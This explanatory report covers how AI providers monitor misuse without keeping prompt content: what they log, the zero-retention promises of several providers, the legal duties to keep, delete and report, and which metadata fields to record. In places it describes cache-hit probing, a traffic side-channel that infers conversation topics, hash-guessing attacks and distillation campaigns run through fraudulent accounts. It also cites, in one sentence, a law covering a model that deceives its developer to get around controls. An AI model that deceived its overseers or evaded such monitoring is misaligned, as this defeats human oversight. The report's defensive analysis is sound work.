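# Overseeing AI use without keeping the content of prompts and responses

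## What AI providers record and what "zero data retention" means

Companies that run large AI models usually monitor for misuse, such as hacking or planning an attack, by examining prompts and responses. Software can check a single message as it passes without keeping a copy, but checking a month of messages together, or investigating after something has gone wrong, requires stored copies. Many organisations that buy access to these models don't allow this. Hospitals and banks, for example, send patient records and account details, and have made promises about where such text may go. A company that wants their business has to oversee its models using what remains: records of who sent a request and when, scores that software computed before the text was discarded, or text that only the buyer holds.

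The provider is the company that runs the model. The customer is the organisation that buys access to it, and the end user is the person or program that sends the requests, often the customer's employee or client.

### The path of one request

Suppose a software firm has built a help-desk assistant on a provider's model, and one of its system administrators types a question. The firm's software adds its own instructions, the earlier conversation and any attached files, then sends everything to the provider over an encrypted connection, which scrambles the data so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. The firm may have logged its own copy before sending the data, and the provider's promises don't cover that copy.

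Other companies also handle the data that the firm sends to the model. As of June 2026, OpenAI's list of outside companies that process customer data includes Cloudflare, which delivers traffic, and six suppliers of cloud infrastructure. When a request goes to one of OpenAI's American or European regional addresses, a Cloudflare service decrypts it inside that region. The text is therefore briefly readable on the systems of a company that the customer may never have dealt with.

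The provider then checks which account sent the request and counts its tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. It uses both to create the billing record, since providers charge by the token. OpenAI classes account details, usage statistics and billing as "system data", separate from customer content.

Next, the provider screens the text with a classifier, a model that scores each prompt or response for signs of misuse and raises a notice, called a flag, when the score is high enough. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models and others on its Azure cloud, runs such classifiers on prompts and responses in real time. Neither the classifiers nor the hosted model stores the text.

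The machine running the model may still keep data derived from a prompt. As the model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate numbers for each token, known as key-value tensors, which let it refer back to earlier text. Saving them in a cache avoids repeating the work when a later request begins with the same text. OpenAI saves these tensors but not the tokens, and it uses a hash of the prompt's first tokens to help route later requests to a machine that already has the tensors. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of data. Recovering the data from the hash is infeasible, but anyone who has the hash can test a guess by hashing the guess and comparing the two. Guesses can also be tested against the cache. OpenAI warns of "cache-hit probing", in which someone submits candidate prompts and watches for cache hits to learn whether matching text has been processed before.

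Caches differ in how long they last and what hardware they use. OpenAI may hold the encrypted numbers in storage on the local machine for up to 24 hours. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* describes two tiers, one in memory and one that writes the numbers to durable storage when memory runs out. Data in both tiers expires within 24 hours, and both are on by default for the models that support them. A customer whose rules forbid any copy on disk therefore has to switch the second tier off.

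If the model calls a tool, the call can create separate records. When Google Cloud's Google Search feature derives search queries from a prompt, Google logs them for up to three days without the customer's identity attached. The equivalent feature for Google Maps stores prompts and outputs for thirty days. Customers who use these features cannot turn the storage off. An outside website or tool server keeps whatever data its own policy allows.

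Some features work only if the provider stores data. When a customer asks OpenAI to run a long job in the background, OpenAI stores the response on disk for roughly ten minutes so that the customer's software can collect it. Uploaded files stay until somebody deletes them or they expire. Separately, the provider by default writes an abuse-monitoring log, which at OpenAI can contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs and is kept for up to 30 days.

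A few requests go on to human reviewers. When Microsoft's algorithms detect signs of abuse, they may select a sample of the customer's prompts and responses, which AI models review first. Microsoft stores text for human review separately. Authorised employees retrieve it by request number, on secured workstations, after a team manager approves. OpenAI may also share flagged samples with outside moderation contractors, including Accenture and TaskUs.

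### Content, metadata and derived signals

These traces fall into three kinds. Raw content is the text, images and files themselves, including whatever an agent (a model that carries out tasks by calling tools) sends to its tools and gets back. Metadata consists of facts about the request other than its content. A derived signal is anything the provider computes from the content and keeps after deleting it. The administrator's request, with invented details, might look like this in each form:

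| Form | What the provider would hold |
|---|---|
| Raw content | "Our backup server at 10.2.0.14 still runs the old file-sharing service. Write a script that checks whether someone could take it over remotely." Also the script the model wrote, and the output from running it |
| Metadata | 3 December, 14:02:11 UTC; account 4471; the sender's network address; the model's name; 1,500 tokens in and 500 out; code tool called once |
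| Derived signals | Cyber-misuse score 0.71; category "vulnerability testing"; summary "wants a script to test a server for remote takeover"; hash of the prompt, beginning 9f2c |

The metadata would look the same whether the user was an administrator or an intruder. The score gives an investigator a reason to look closer, but no content to examine. Even the full text does not settle whether the server belongs to the user, though an investigator could start from the server's address.

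Derived signals vary widely in how much they reveal. A score of 0.71 reveals almost nothing about the firm, while the one-line summary reveals most of what a rival or a thief would want to know. The hash is unreadable on its own, but anyone with a list of likely prompts can learn a lot by checking which of them match it. Some derived signals can therefore remain sensitive even after the original text is gone.

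Contracts can differ on whether "metadata" includes derived signals. OpenAI's documentation describes classifier outputs as "metadata derived from that customer content", so a customer who agrees to let a provider keep metadata should ask whether that includes classifier scores. Providers may also keep the scores longer than the text. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a chat as breaking its usage policy, the company keeps the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the scores for up to seven.

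### What the promise covers

Zero data retention, or ZDR, is a provider's contractual promise to customers not to store their prompts and responses once it has processed a request, with stated exceptions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) says that the company "does not retain their prompts or model responses after a request is processed". Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that the company does not store prompts or responses "at rest", meaning on disk or in other lasting storage, after it returns the response. Under either wording, the provider's software still processes the full text of prompts and responses, and its filters still score that text.

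Metadata and many derived signals fall outside zero data retention agreements. For example, Anthropic states that under these agreements it "still retains UserSafety classifier results" to enforce its policy.

It is less clear whether caching counts as retention. OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, holds that caching is never retention when the customer asks for it, and considers the question open only when caching is automatic. Anthropic allows a prompt cache held in memory under ZDR, but excludes a feature called message threads, which also stays in memory and disappears within an hour of its last use. The difference seems to be that a thread holds the conversation itself, while a cache holds numbers computed from it. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because a model that resumes from the cached numbers can continue as if it had the text, and could presumably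 repeat the text on request.

ZDR does not cover every feature. Of the 28 endpoints (separate addresses for separate functions) that OpenAI listed in November 2026, 13 were eligible. The ineligible ones include file storage, batch jobs and hosted agents, and Anthropic excludes its own hosted agents too. The exclusion of agents matters because a record would be most useful for long agent tasks, which also often contain the most sensitive text. Anthropic's API lets ZDR customers use ineligible features, but ZDR does not cover the data involved. Anthropic does disable certain features that need storage in the enterprise version of Claude Code, its programming assistant, but a developer who signs in with a personal account has no ZDR cover. ZDR also never applied to ChatGPT's consumer plans (Free, Plus, Go and Pro), according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep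 zero data retention*.

The ZDR exception that matters most for oversight is for flagged content, which Anthropic and OpenAI handle differently. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a session, it may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years. OpenAI says its staff do not get access to a ZDR customer's content even after a flag, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for review because the law requires it to report them. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for a particular model, with advance written notice. An investigator at Anthropic may therefore have the text of the flagged requests, while one at OpenAI would have a category and a severity level and would have to ask the customer for the rest.

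Customers mostly have to trust a provider's promise of zero data retention. Microsoft lets an approved customer look up the "ContentLogging" setting, which reads "false" when storage for abuse monitoring is off. This confirms how Microsoft has configured the account, but it doesn't let anyone outside Microsoft check what is on the disks.

### Not stored, not trained on, not readable by staff

In its August announcement, OpenAI said that it does not retain the content, that its personnel cannot review it, and that it does not train models on enterprise data unless the customer opts in. These are separate claims, though people often confuse them. For example, OpenAI has excluded API data from training by default since March 2023 while logging the same data for up to 30 days.

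Providers can also keep text in storage that staff cannot normally open. Anthropic does this for its most capable models, under a rule that set off a dispute with customers in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts the rule with OpenAI's approach. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that by default no employee can read the retained conversations, that a small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled path, for instance after a flag, and that a log the reviewers cannot alter records each access. OpenAI has two fallback arrangements for customers who lose ZDR on a given model. None of the arrangements below permits training without the customer's agreement.

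| Arrangement | Text the provider stores | Who at the provider may read it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default API | Prompts and responses, up to 30 days | Reviewers, including outside contractors, for flagged samples |
| OpenAI, ZDR | None, except images flagged as possible child abuse | Reviewers, for those images |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | Prompts and responses, in encrypted logs | Nobody, except for those images or where the law requires it |
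| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Text that classifiers mark as a possible violation | Human reviewers |
| Anthropic, most capable models | Prompts and responses, 30 days | Approved reviewers, through the controlled path |

### What the log is for, and whom it should be safe from

An oversight log serves three purposes. The first is to detect misuse, which mostly requires software to process the text at some point and retain enough information to connect one request with the next. Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" without human review. The second is to investigate incidents. If the administrator's script turns up three weeks later in a break-in at another company, someone will want to know which account asked for it, what exactly the model wrote and who else received something similar. Investigators value raw content because nobody could have listed those questions in advance.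 The third is to prove to an outsider, such as a regulator or the customer, what happened. This requires a complete and unaltered log, but in principle the log need not include any content.

Different privacy measures protect against different parties. Access controls and review logs restrain the provider's staff but do little against a thief who has an administrator's credentials. Encryption stops a thief who copies the disks from reading the text, unless the thief also gets the keys. A provider that holds the keys can still decrypt the text for a court or a government. If only the customer holds them, as in an option OpenAI was developing in August 2026, the court has to go to the customer.

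Deleting text protects it from all of these parties, but only once it has been deleted. In their lawsuit against OpenAI, the New York Times and other plaintiffs asked the court to make the company retain all user content from then on. OpenAI says the demand affected ordinary API customers but not those using ZDR endpoints. A promise not to train on the data addresses the risk that a later model might reproduce the text, but doesn't protect the text from any of these parties.

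A hypothetical provider handles 10 million requests a day, and each request and its response together contain about 8 kilobytes of text. That adds up to 80 gigabytes a day, or 2.4 terabytes a month, which fits on one ordinary hard drive, so the cost of storage is no reason to delete the text. If 100 of the day's requests are seriously harmful, they and their responses fill only 800 kilobytes, less than many photographs. If the provider knew which 100 they were, it could keep those and delete everything else.

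The provider cannot tell from a flag alone whether a request is harmful, because classifiers also flag some harmless requests. If the classifier's false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags, is 1%, the provider gets about 100,000 false flags a day. At 0.1%, it gets about 10,000, or roughly a hundred for each real one, even if the classifier catches every harmful request. If the provider kept the text, a reviewer could read each flagged request and discard the obvious mistakes. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the reviewer has only the score, the metadata and whatever else the provider computed before deleting the text.

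## Finding out what the law requires you to keep, delete and report

The law partly determines whether a provider may discard the text and work from scores and metadata. Some statutes require companies to keep records of what their AI systems do. Others require them to delete personal data, or to report incidents that may be hard to explain without the text. A court can also suspend a company's deletion policy during a lawsuit, as happened to OpenAI in May 2025. For each duty, a company has to work out whether it can comply using a content-free log, which is a record of requests that holds metadata and derived signals but no prompts or responses.

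### Event logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places its logging duties only on "high-risk" systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the main high-risk areas in the Act's Annex III: employment, education, law enforcement, migration, essential services and the administration of justice. Products that EU safety law already regulates, and their safety components, can also be high-risk under Annex I. A help-desk assistant for system administrators would normally fall outside both annexes.

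The Act uses the word "provider" differently from the AI industry. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* includes the Act's definitions alongside the text. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system. Suppose a software firm builds a tool that ranks job applicants on top of another company's model, and employers buy it. The firm is the provider and each employer is a deployer. The company running the model is neither for that tool, so the logging duties fall on the software firm and the employers. From here on, "system provider" means a provider in the Act's sense.

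The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be capable of the "automatic recording of events (logs)" for as long as they exist. The logs have to cover events relevant to spotting situations in which the system may become dangerous or has changed substantially, monitoring it after it goes on the market, and helping deployers monitor it in use. The article doesn't define an event or mention prompts or responses.

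It specifies what the log must contain for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a watchlist. That log must include the start and end time of each use, the database searched, the people who verified the result, and "the input data for which the search has led to a match". Because lawmakers required input data only for this use, other systems can arguably comply without logging any content.

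Article 12 also requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", which is an argument against this reading. A regulator who suspects that the hiring tool marks down older applicants would learn almost nothing from timestamps and token counts, and would want the applications and the rankings. So a content-free log probably satisfies the wording of Article 12 for most systems, but a firm selling a hiring tool would be unwise to rely on one.

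*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that even logs with full inputs and outputs are inadequate when people and AI systems work together. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over who was responsible for what, or to human oversight that nobody exercised. If that is right, some of the missing information is metadata that keeping more text would not supply, such as who reviewed a result, when, and whether they overruled it.

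*Article 19*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires system providers to keep logs for at least six months "to the extent such logs are under their control", and the European Commission's *Article 26* puts the same duty on deployers. A model company that deletes everything therefore doesn't put its customers in breach of these two articles, because they never controlled its logs. But Article 12 still requires the customer's system to be able to record events, so the hiring-tool firm has to build its own log. Banks and other financial institutions keep their logs with the records that financial law already requires.

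These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but nine days before that the EU published an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for the Annex I products. It did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

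The amending law also lets the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI, order certain companies now "to retain all data and documents deemed to be necessary" to judge whether they comply with the Act. This power covers AI built into the largest online platforms and most systems whose model and application come from the same company, which would include a model company's own chatbot. Companies that disobey can be fined. The wording does not limit such an order to metadata, but it is less clear whether the Office could make a company start storing text that it has never stored.

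### Minimisation and erasure under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, limits what a company may keep. It covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, and prompts contain a lot of it. Article 5(1)(c) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose it is used for. Article 5(1)(e) lets a company keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as is necessary for that purpose. After that, the company must delete the data or alter it so that nobody can be identified.

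Under these rules, a company may store prompts if it can justify doing so. Whether storage is "necessary" for catching misuse depends on how well the company could catch misuse without it. Keeping 30 days of everybody's text is hard to defend if a classifier that scores each request as it arrives finds nearly all the harmful ones, but much easier if some attacks only become visible over several weeks. Measurements of how much less misuse the company catches without stored content are therefore also evidence on the legal question, and the company should want them whatever they show.

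A log without content is easier to justify, but it is not exempt, because an account name, a network address or a one-line summary of what somebody asked can identify a person. Anthropic's seven-year retention of classifier scores would need a separate justification from the one for the flagged text.

Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased "without undue delay" in certain cases, such as when the company no longer needs it or when the person withdraws the consent the company relied on. When a business uses a model, the business is usually the "controller", which decides what the data is for, and the model company is a "processor" acting on its instructions. If a patient asks a hospital to erase her records, the hospital must also get its suppliers to erase their copies. Under ZDR the model company has no text to erase, but it may have scores and request records that contain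 the patient's identifier, and it needs a way to find them. Erasure is harder when records are kept in a log that nobody can alter, but designers can keep the personal data outside the log and store only a commitment to it, a fingerprint that hides the data.

The AI Act and the GDPR each make an exception for the other. Article 19 of the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months "unless provided otherwise" in other law, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data". Article 17 of the GDPR removes the right to erasure where EU or national law requires the company to keep the data. The most sensible reading is probably that a company may refuse to erase the events Article 12 of the AI Act requires it to log until the minimum period ends. The exception would not cover any prompt text logged beyond that requirement, so a company that logs more than it needs to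 would have more erasure work.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 of the AI Act requires system providers to report serious incidents to national authorities, or to the AI Office for the systems it supervises. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets a deadline of 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, shortened to 10 if someone has died and to 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

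Suppose a tool that ranks emergency calls gives a heart attack low priority and the caller dies. A content-free log could show when the call came in, which version of the model handled it and whether the dispatcher overruled it. That is enough for a first report within ten days. Investigators would almost certainly need the transcript to find out why the model ranked the call as it did, so somebody has to keep one, though it could be the emergency service rather than the company running the model. Deployers must tell the system provider about a serious incident immediately, so the two have a reason to agree in advance on who can produce the transcript.

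*EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing, explains that provisions the amendments did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026. These include the reporting duty in Article 73. But the rules that decide which systems are high-risk were postponed, so the duty applies to little before December 2027. The European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), but the final guidance had still not appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum updated its timeline after the amendments.

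Since August 2025, companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty. Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents. The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can voluntarily sign to show compliance, sets deadlines of two to fifteen days. It calls for a root cause analysis that includes the model outputs that led to the incident and the inputs that produced them. Signatories keep their incident documentation for at least five years.

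This part of the code is hard to follow under ZDR. A signatory that deleted the inputs and outputs can't describe them unless its customer kept a copy and agrees to share it. Deleting them is not in itself a breach, because the code doesn't require anyone to store all prompts in case one of them matters later. But the signatory's report would contain less detail than the code provides for, when a regulator most wants it.

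The American state laws require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective from 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

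California's definition of a reportable incident covers catastrophic harm; deaths or injuries resulting from stolen model weights or loss of control over a model; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. A company could write this from a content-free log and news of the harm, except when the incident is deception by the model. To notice that, a person or program has to examine what the model wrote and did.

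### Images of child sexual abuse

American law on child sexual abuse material gives the clearest example of a duty that a log without content cannot meet. The federal statute, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *18 U.S.C. § 2258A*, requires an online service to report such material "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of it. Reports go to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*, a report also counts as a request to preserve the reported content in secure storage for one year. The U.S. Congress raised that period from 90 days in 2024 through the *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act*, which also lets companies keep the material longer. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the current text, a company that knowingly fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000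 for a first offence if it has at least 100 million monthly users, and up to $600,000 if it has fewer.

The statute does not require a company to scan for anything. The duty to report begins with knowledge, and a classifier's score alone may not count as knowledge, since classifiers make mistakes. A person has to look at the image, so the company has to keep it until someone does. This is why OpenAI excepts flagged images from its ZDR promise. The law requires preservation only after a report. Before that, a company keeps a flagged image because it has chosen to scan and needs to review the image before reporting it.

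Hashes can replace content for part of this work. Counsel Stack's *18 U.S.C. § 2258C* allows providers to receive hash values from CyberTipline reports, but not the images themselves, and to check uploads against a list of known images. A newly generated image won't match anything on the list, so AI output still needs the classifier and the reviewer.

The 2024 law extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors, either of which could appear in text alone. A company whose staff can never read a ZDR customer's text would seldom have the knowledge that triggers the duty to report them.

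The EU's amending law added a ban to the AI Act that starts on 2 December 2026. It covers systems that foreseeably generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of real people without their consent, if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent such output and to correct misuse that it observes or that others report. The law's preamble gives filtering and abuse detection as examples of safeguards, and adds that any follow-up of misuse cases must respect data-protection law. It does not require stored prompts, so a filter that checks each request without storing it is compatible with the ban, provided it works reliably.

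### The New York Times v. OpenAI

A court can override a company's deletion policy even if the company complies with every statute above. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles to train language models, and other news organisations brought similar cases. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's models reproduce articles word for word. The most direct evidence of that would be in users' chats, some of which OpenAI was deleting.

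The plaintiffs raised the deletions in January 2025. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025) recounts in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* that she at first refused to order "wholesale preservation". Instead, she asked OpenAI whether it could separate the chats users wanted deleted, or anonymise them. OpenAI objected to a "carte blanche, preserve everything request", citing its users' wishes and numerous privacy laws.

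By May OpenAI had still not said whether it would voluntarily set the deleted chats aside, and the plaintiffs had produced figures suggesting there were many. On 13 May Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. The software developer Simon Willison noted that the order covered "temporary" chats and paying customers' API outputs, which OpenAI had until then kept for 30 days.

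The next day, OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider the order. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the order would force it to disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people, as well as to businesses, schools and governments. Wang refused on 16 May. In June the company took its objection to the district judge, calling the order "sweeping" and "unprecedented" in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025).

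The duty to save new data ended by agreement as of 26 September 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to continue preserving the outputs of accounts linked to about ninety web domains that the plaintiffs had named, many of them small news sites. Account metadata was enough to identify these accounts, so a narrower order of this kind might have been possible from the start.

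By then the parties were disputing which chats OpenAI had to hand over. On 7 November Wang ordered it to produce 20 million conversations, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. The order did not affect business, education or API customers. Wang rejected OpenAI's proposal to search for the conversations that involved the plaintiffs and produce only those, and in December she declined to reconsider. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her rulings on 5 January 2026, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports.

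Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the protections Wang relied on when she considered the users' privacy: cutting tens of billions of logs to 20 million, removing details that identify users, and restricting by court order how the parties could use the data. None of these removes the text, and people often identify themselves in what they type.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop models repeating copyrighted books and articles. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) adds that she put off deciding on the plaintiffs' request to penalise OpenAI.

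The case shows that a court can obtain any text a company has stored and can order the company to stop deleting it. A company can therefore keep a promise to delete text after 30 days only if no court orders otherwise. For a provider that handles 10 million requests and 80 gigabytes of text a day, an order lasting as long as this one, 136 days, would leave about 1.4 billion requests and their responses in storage, or roughly 11 terabytes, nearly all of it from people with no connection to the lawsuit.

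OpenAI says the order did not apply to its ZDR endpoints, presumably because they don't log prompts and responses. But in *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in California ordered a file-sharing search site to preserve and produce data about its users' requests that the site had chosen not to log and that existed only briefly in its servers' working memory. That data was a few fields per request, and a judge might well find it disproportionate to demand the same for all the text passing through a large AI service. Even so, a provider shouldn't promise customers that no court could ever require it to start recording.

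A court can make the same orders about a log that contains no content. Such a log would have been little use to the Times, which needed to see whether the outputs matched its articles. But a plaintiff who wants to know how often a company's own classifier flagged a certain kind of request would ask for the classifier scores in the log.

### The duties side by side

The table uses "provider" in each law's own sense. Where content is needed, the last column also says when.

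| Duty | Who bears it | What to keep | For how long | Is content needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Automatic event logs under their control | At least 6 months; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not expressly, except inputs that lead to a biometric match |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same logs, where they control them | At least 6 months; same dates | As above |
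| AI Office retention order | Mainly companies that make both the model and the system | Whatever the order names | Until the Office releases it | If the order includes it |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Enough to report and investigate | No period stated | Rarely for the first report, often for the investigation |
| AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models | Incident documentation | At least 5 years under the code | Yes, for the inputs and outputs behind an incident |
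| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | Enough to describe the incident | No period stated for usage logs | Usually not |
| 18 U.S.C. § 2258A | Online services | The contents of each CyberTipline report | 1 year, longer by choice | Yes |
| GDPR, Articles 5 and 17 | Controllers, and processors on their behalf | No more than the purpose needs | No longer than the purpose needs | No; storing it needs a justification |
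| US court order | A party to the lawsuit | Relevant data that exists | Until the court lifts the order | If it exists and is relevant |

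## Choosing which fields to record

The laws leave providers a lot of choice over which metadata and derived signals to keep. A provider has to choose before it deletes the text, because it can't compute missing fields afterwards. Each field helps to find some kinds of misuse but also reveals something to anyone who obtains the log, such as a thief, a court or a curious employee. A few fields look like meaningless numbers but reveal nearly everything the user typed.

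### What online services find without reading content

Messaging and social media companies have dealt with this problem for longer than AI companies. Pfefferkorn (2022), in *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, surveyed 13 people at 11 companies and organisations about how they detect abuse. The services ranged from a website with 2,000 monthly users to WhatsApp, with two billion. Nine of the 13 respondents said their service uses metadata. All nine services use the network address, the account name and how often the account acts, and eight use the account's age and earlier reports against it.

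All nine use metadata to look for spam and bots, and eight use it to look for phishing or malware and for child sexual abuse images. Only five use it to look for harassment, terrorism or misinformation, two for hate speech and one for self-harm. This makes sense because spammers send messages in unusual volumes, while a hateful message has metadata like any other message's.

Pfefferkorn also asked which technique was most useful against each of 12 types of abuse. User reports came first for nine of them, including harassment, hate speech and terrorism. Automated scanning of content came first for child sexual abuse images, with seven votes to two for user reports and none for metadata. Among all respondents, metadata never came first alone, though it tied for first on spam. Among the nine services that also scan content, it came first for bots. The sample is small, the answers date from 2021,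 and the survey didn't define "most useful", so these counts are only a rough guide.

The results for spam and bots probably carry over to AI services, which face networks of fake accounts and people who resell access. But AI services can't rely on user reports in the same way. Someone who receives a threat can report the sender, but when a person asks a model for help with a break-in, no one else is in the chat to report it. The victim may come forward weeks later without knowing that a model was involved. Customers can report their own users, and other AI companies can pass on tips, but a provider can't count on either. Several of the surveyed services also used metadata to pick out content for a moderator to read, which a provider can't do if it hasn't kept the text.

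Unlike encrypted messaging services, AI providers can compute scores and hashes from the text before deleting it.

### Accounts, payments and network addresses

Identifiers are the best way to connect requests with each other. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns to train rival models on answers from its model Claude. The campaigns generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic used network addresses and other request metadata to attribute them to the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Accounts in the DeepSeek campaign shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, so banning accounts one at a time would have achieved little.

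Anthropic also had the prompts, which showed what the campaigns were meant to extract. Without them, it could probably still have linked the accounts, but would have found it harder to tell a rival laboratory from a large business with unusual payment methods.

The same metadata can identify people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and anyone with a similar log could try to identify a hospital's doctors the same way. A network address may also reveal a person's employer or town.

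Network addresses are less useful for business customers, whose requests may all come from the customer's own server. The provider can then tell end users apart only if the customer's software sends a stable pseudonym for each one. Providers should ask for these pseudonyms, because without them they can only monitor the account's traffic as a whole, which one intruder among 5,000 employees would barely change.

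### Times, token counts and tool names

Investigators can use timestamps to find accounts that act in coordination and to match a request to an event elsewhere. Timestamps also reveal when people work. Token counts help detect bulk extraction of a model's answers, and the provider needs them for billing anyway. But research on encrypted traffic suggests that the size and timing of a response can reveal its topic.

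Most AI services send a response piece by piece as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each piece or the time between pieces. In *Whisper Leak*, a Microsoft study, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could detect a conversation's topic from these sizes and timings. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, mixed in with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timings alone. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 97% on a measure where 100% means it ranked every money-laundering conversation above all the others.

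McDonald and Bar Or also projected what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find at least 5% of these conversations, and usually 20%, with no false alarms. These projections are uncertain because the paper's figures imply that each test included only about 2,300 unrelated conversations. If an eavesdropper found 20% of the money laundering conversations, a single false alarm in the test would have cut the projected precision (the share of alarms that are correct) from 100% to under 5%. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. The study is good evidence that sizes and timings carry information about the topic, but weaker evidence that anyone could pick out rare conversations on a busy network.

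The eavesdropper in this study sees only network traffic, not the provider's log. But if the log recorded the size and time of every piece of a streamed response, anyone who obtained it could run the same attack on months of old conversations. After the researchers reported the problem, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random padding to their streamed responses, which reduced the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9% in a test on one model. Padding doesn't prevent an attack that uses the log if the log records the sizes before padding.

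One total per response reveals much less, but McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work in which the total number of output tokens revealed the language of a translation. A provider can round the totals in its oversight log to the nearest hundred tokens and keep exact counts only as daily totals in its billing system.

Recording the name of each tool a model calls helps to distinguish kinds of agent work. A session that alternates between scanning networks and running code looks different from one that searches a help-desk manual. But customers can name their own tools, and a name like "lookup_hiv_result" reveals what the conversation was about, even if the log omits everything the model sent to the tool. It is safer to record only the kind of tool, chosen from a fixed list such as code execution, web search or database query.

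### Risk scores and category labels

A risk score is hard to leave out because it estimates whether a request was harmful, while the other fields so far describe how an account behaves. Recording the score also lets a provider notice an account whose requests keep scoring just below the level that raises a flag.

The classifier's label can be much more sensitive than its score. "Self-harm" next to an employee's pseudonym is a statement about that person's health even if the classifier was wrong, which will often be the case because false flags can far outnumber real ones.

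Many precise scores together, such as 20 category scores stored to two decimal places, give a provider a rough summary of the request's topic. The provider could instead store only the highest-scoring category, with the score in one of four bands. It should also record the classifier's version, because a score of 0.71 may mean something different after retraining.

### Hashes of the prompt

A plain hash of the prompt shows when two accounts have sent exactly the same text. It also lets an investigator who already has a harmful prompt check whether anyone sent it. The hash is easy to evade, since changing a single character of the prompt changes it. McDonald and Bar Or added random spaces to their repeated questions to avoid interference from caches, which would have given every copy a different hash.

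Plain hashes are also easy to attack by guessing. A modern graphics card can compute more than a billion hashes of short texts a second, so an attacker can hash a list of a billion likely prompts in about a second. The attacker can compare each hash with every record in the log, so the list only has to be hashed once to check all 10 million of the day's requests.

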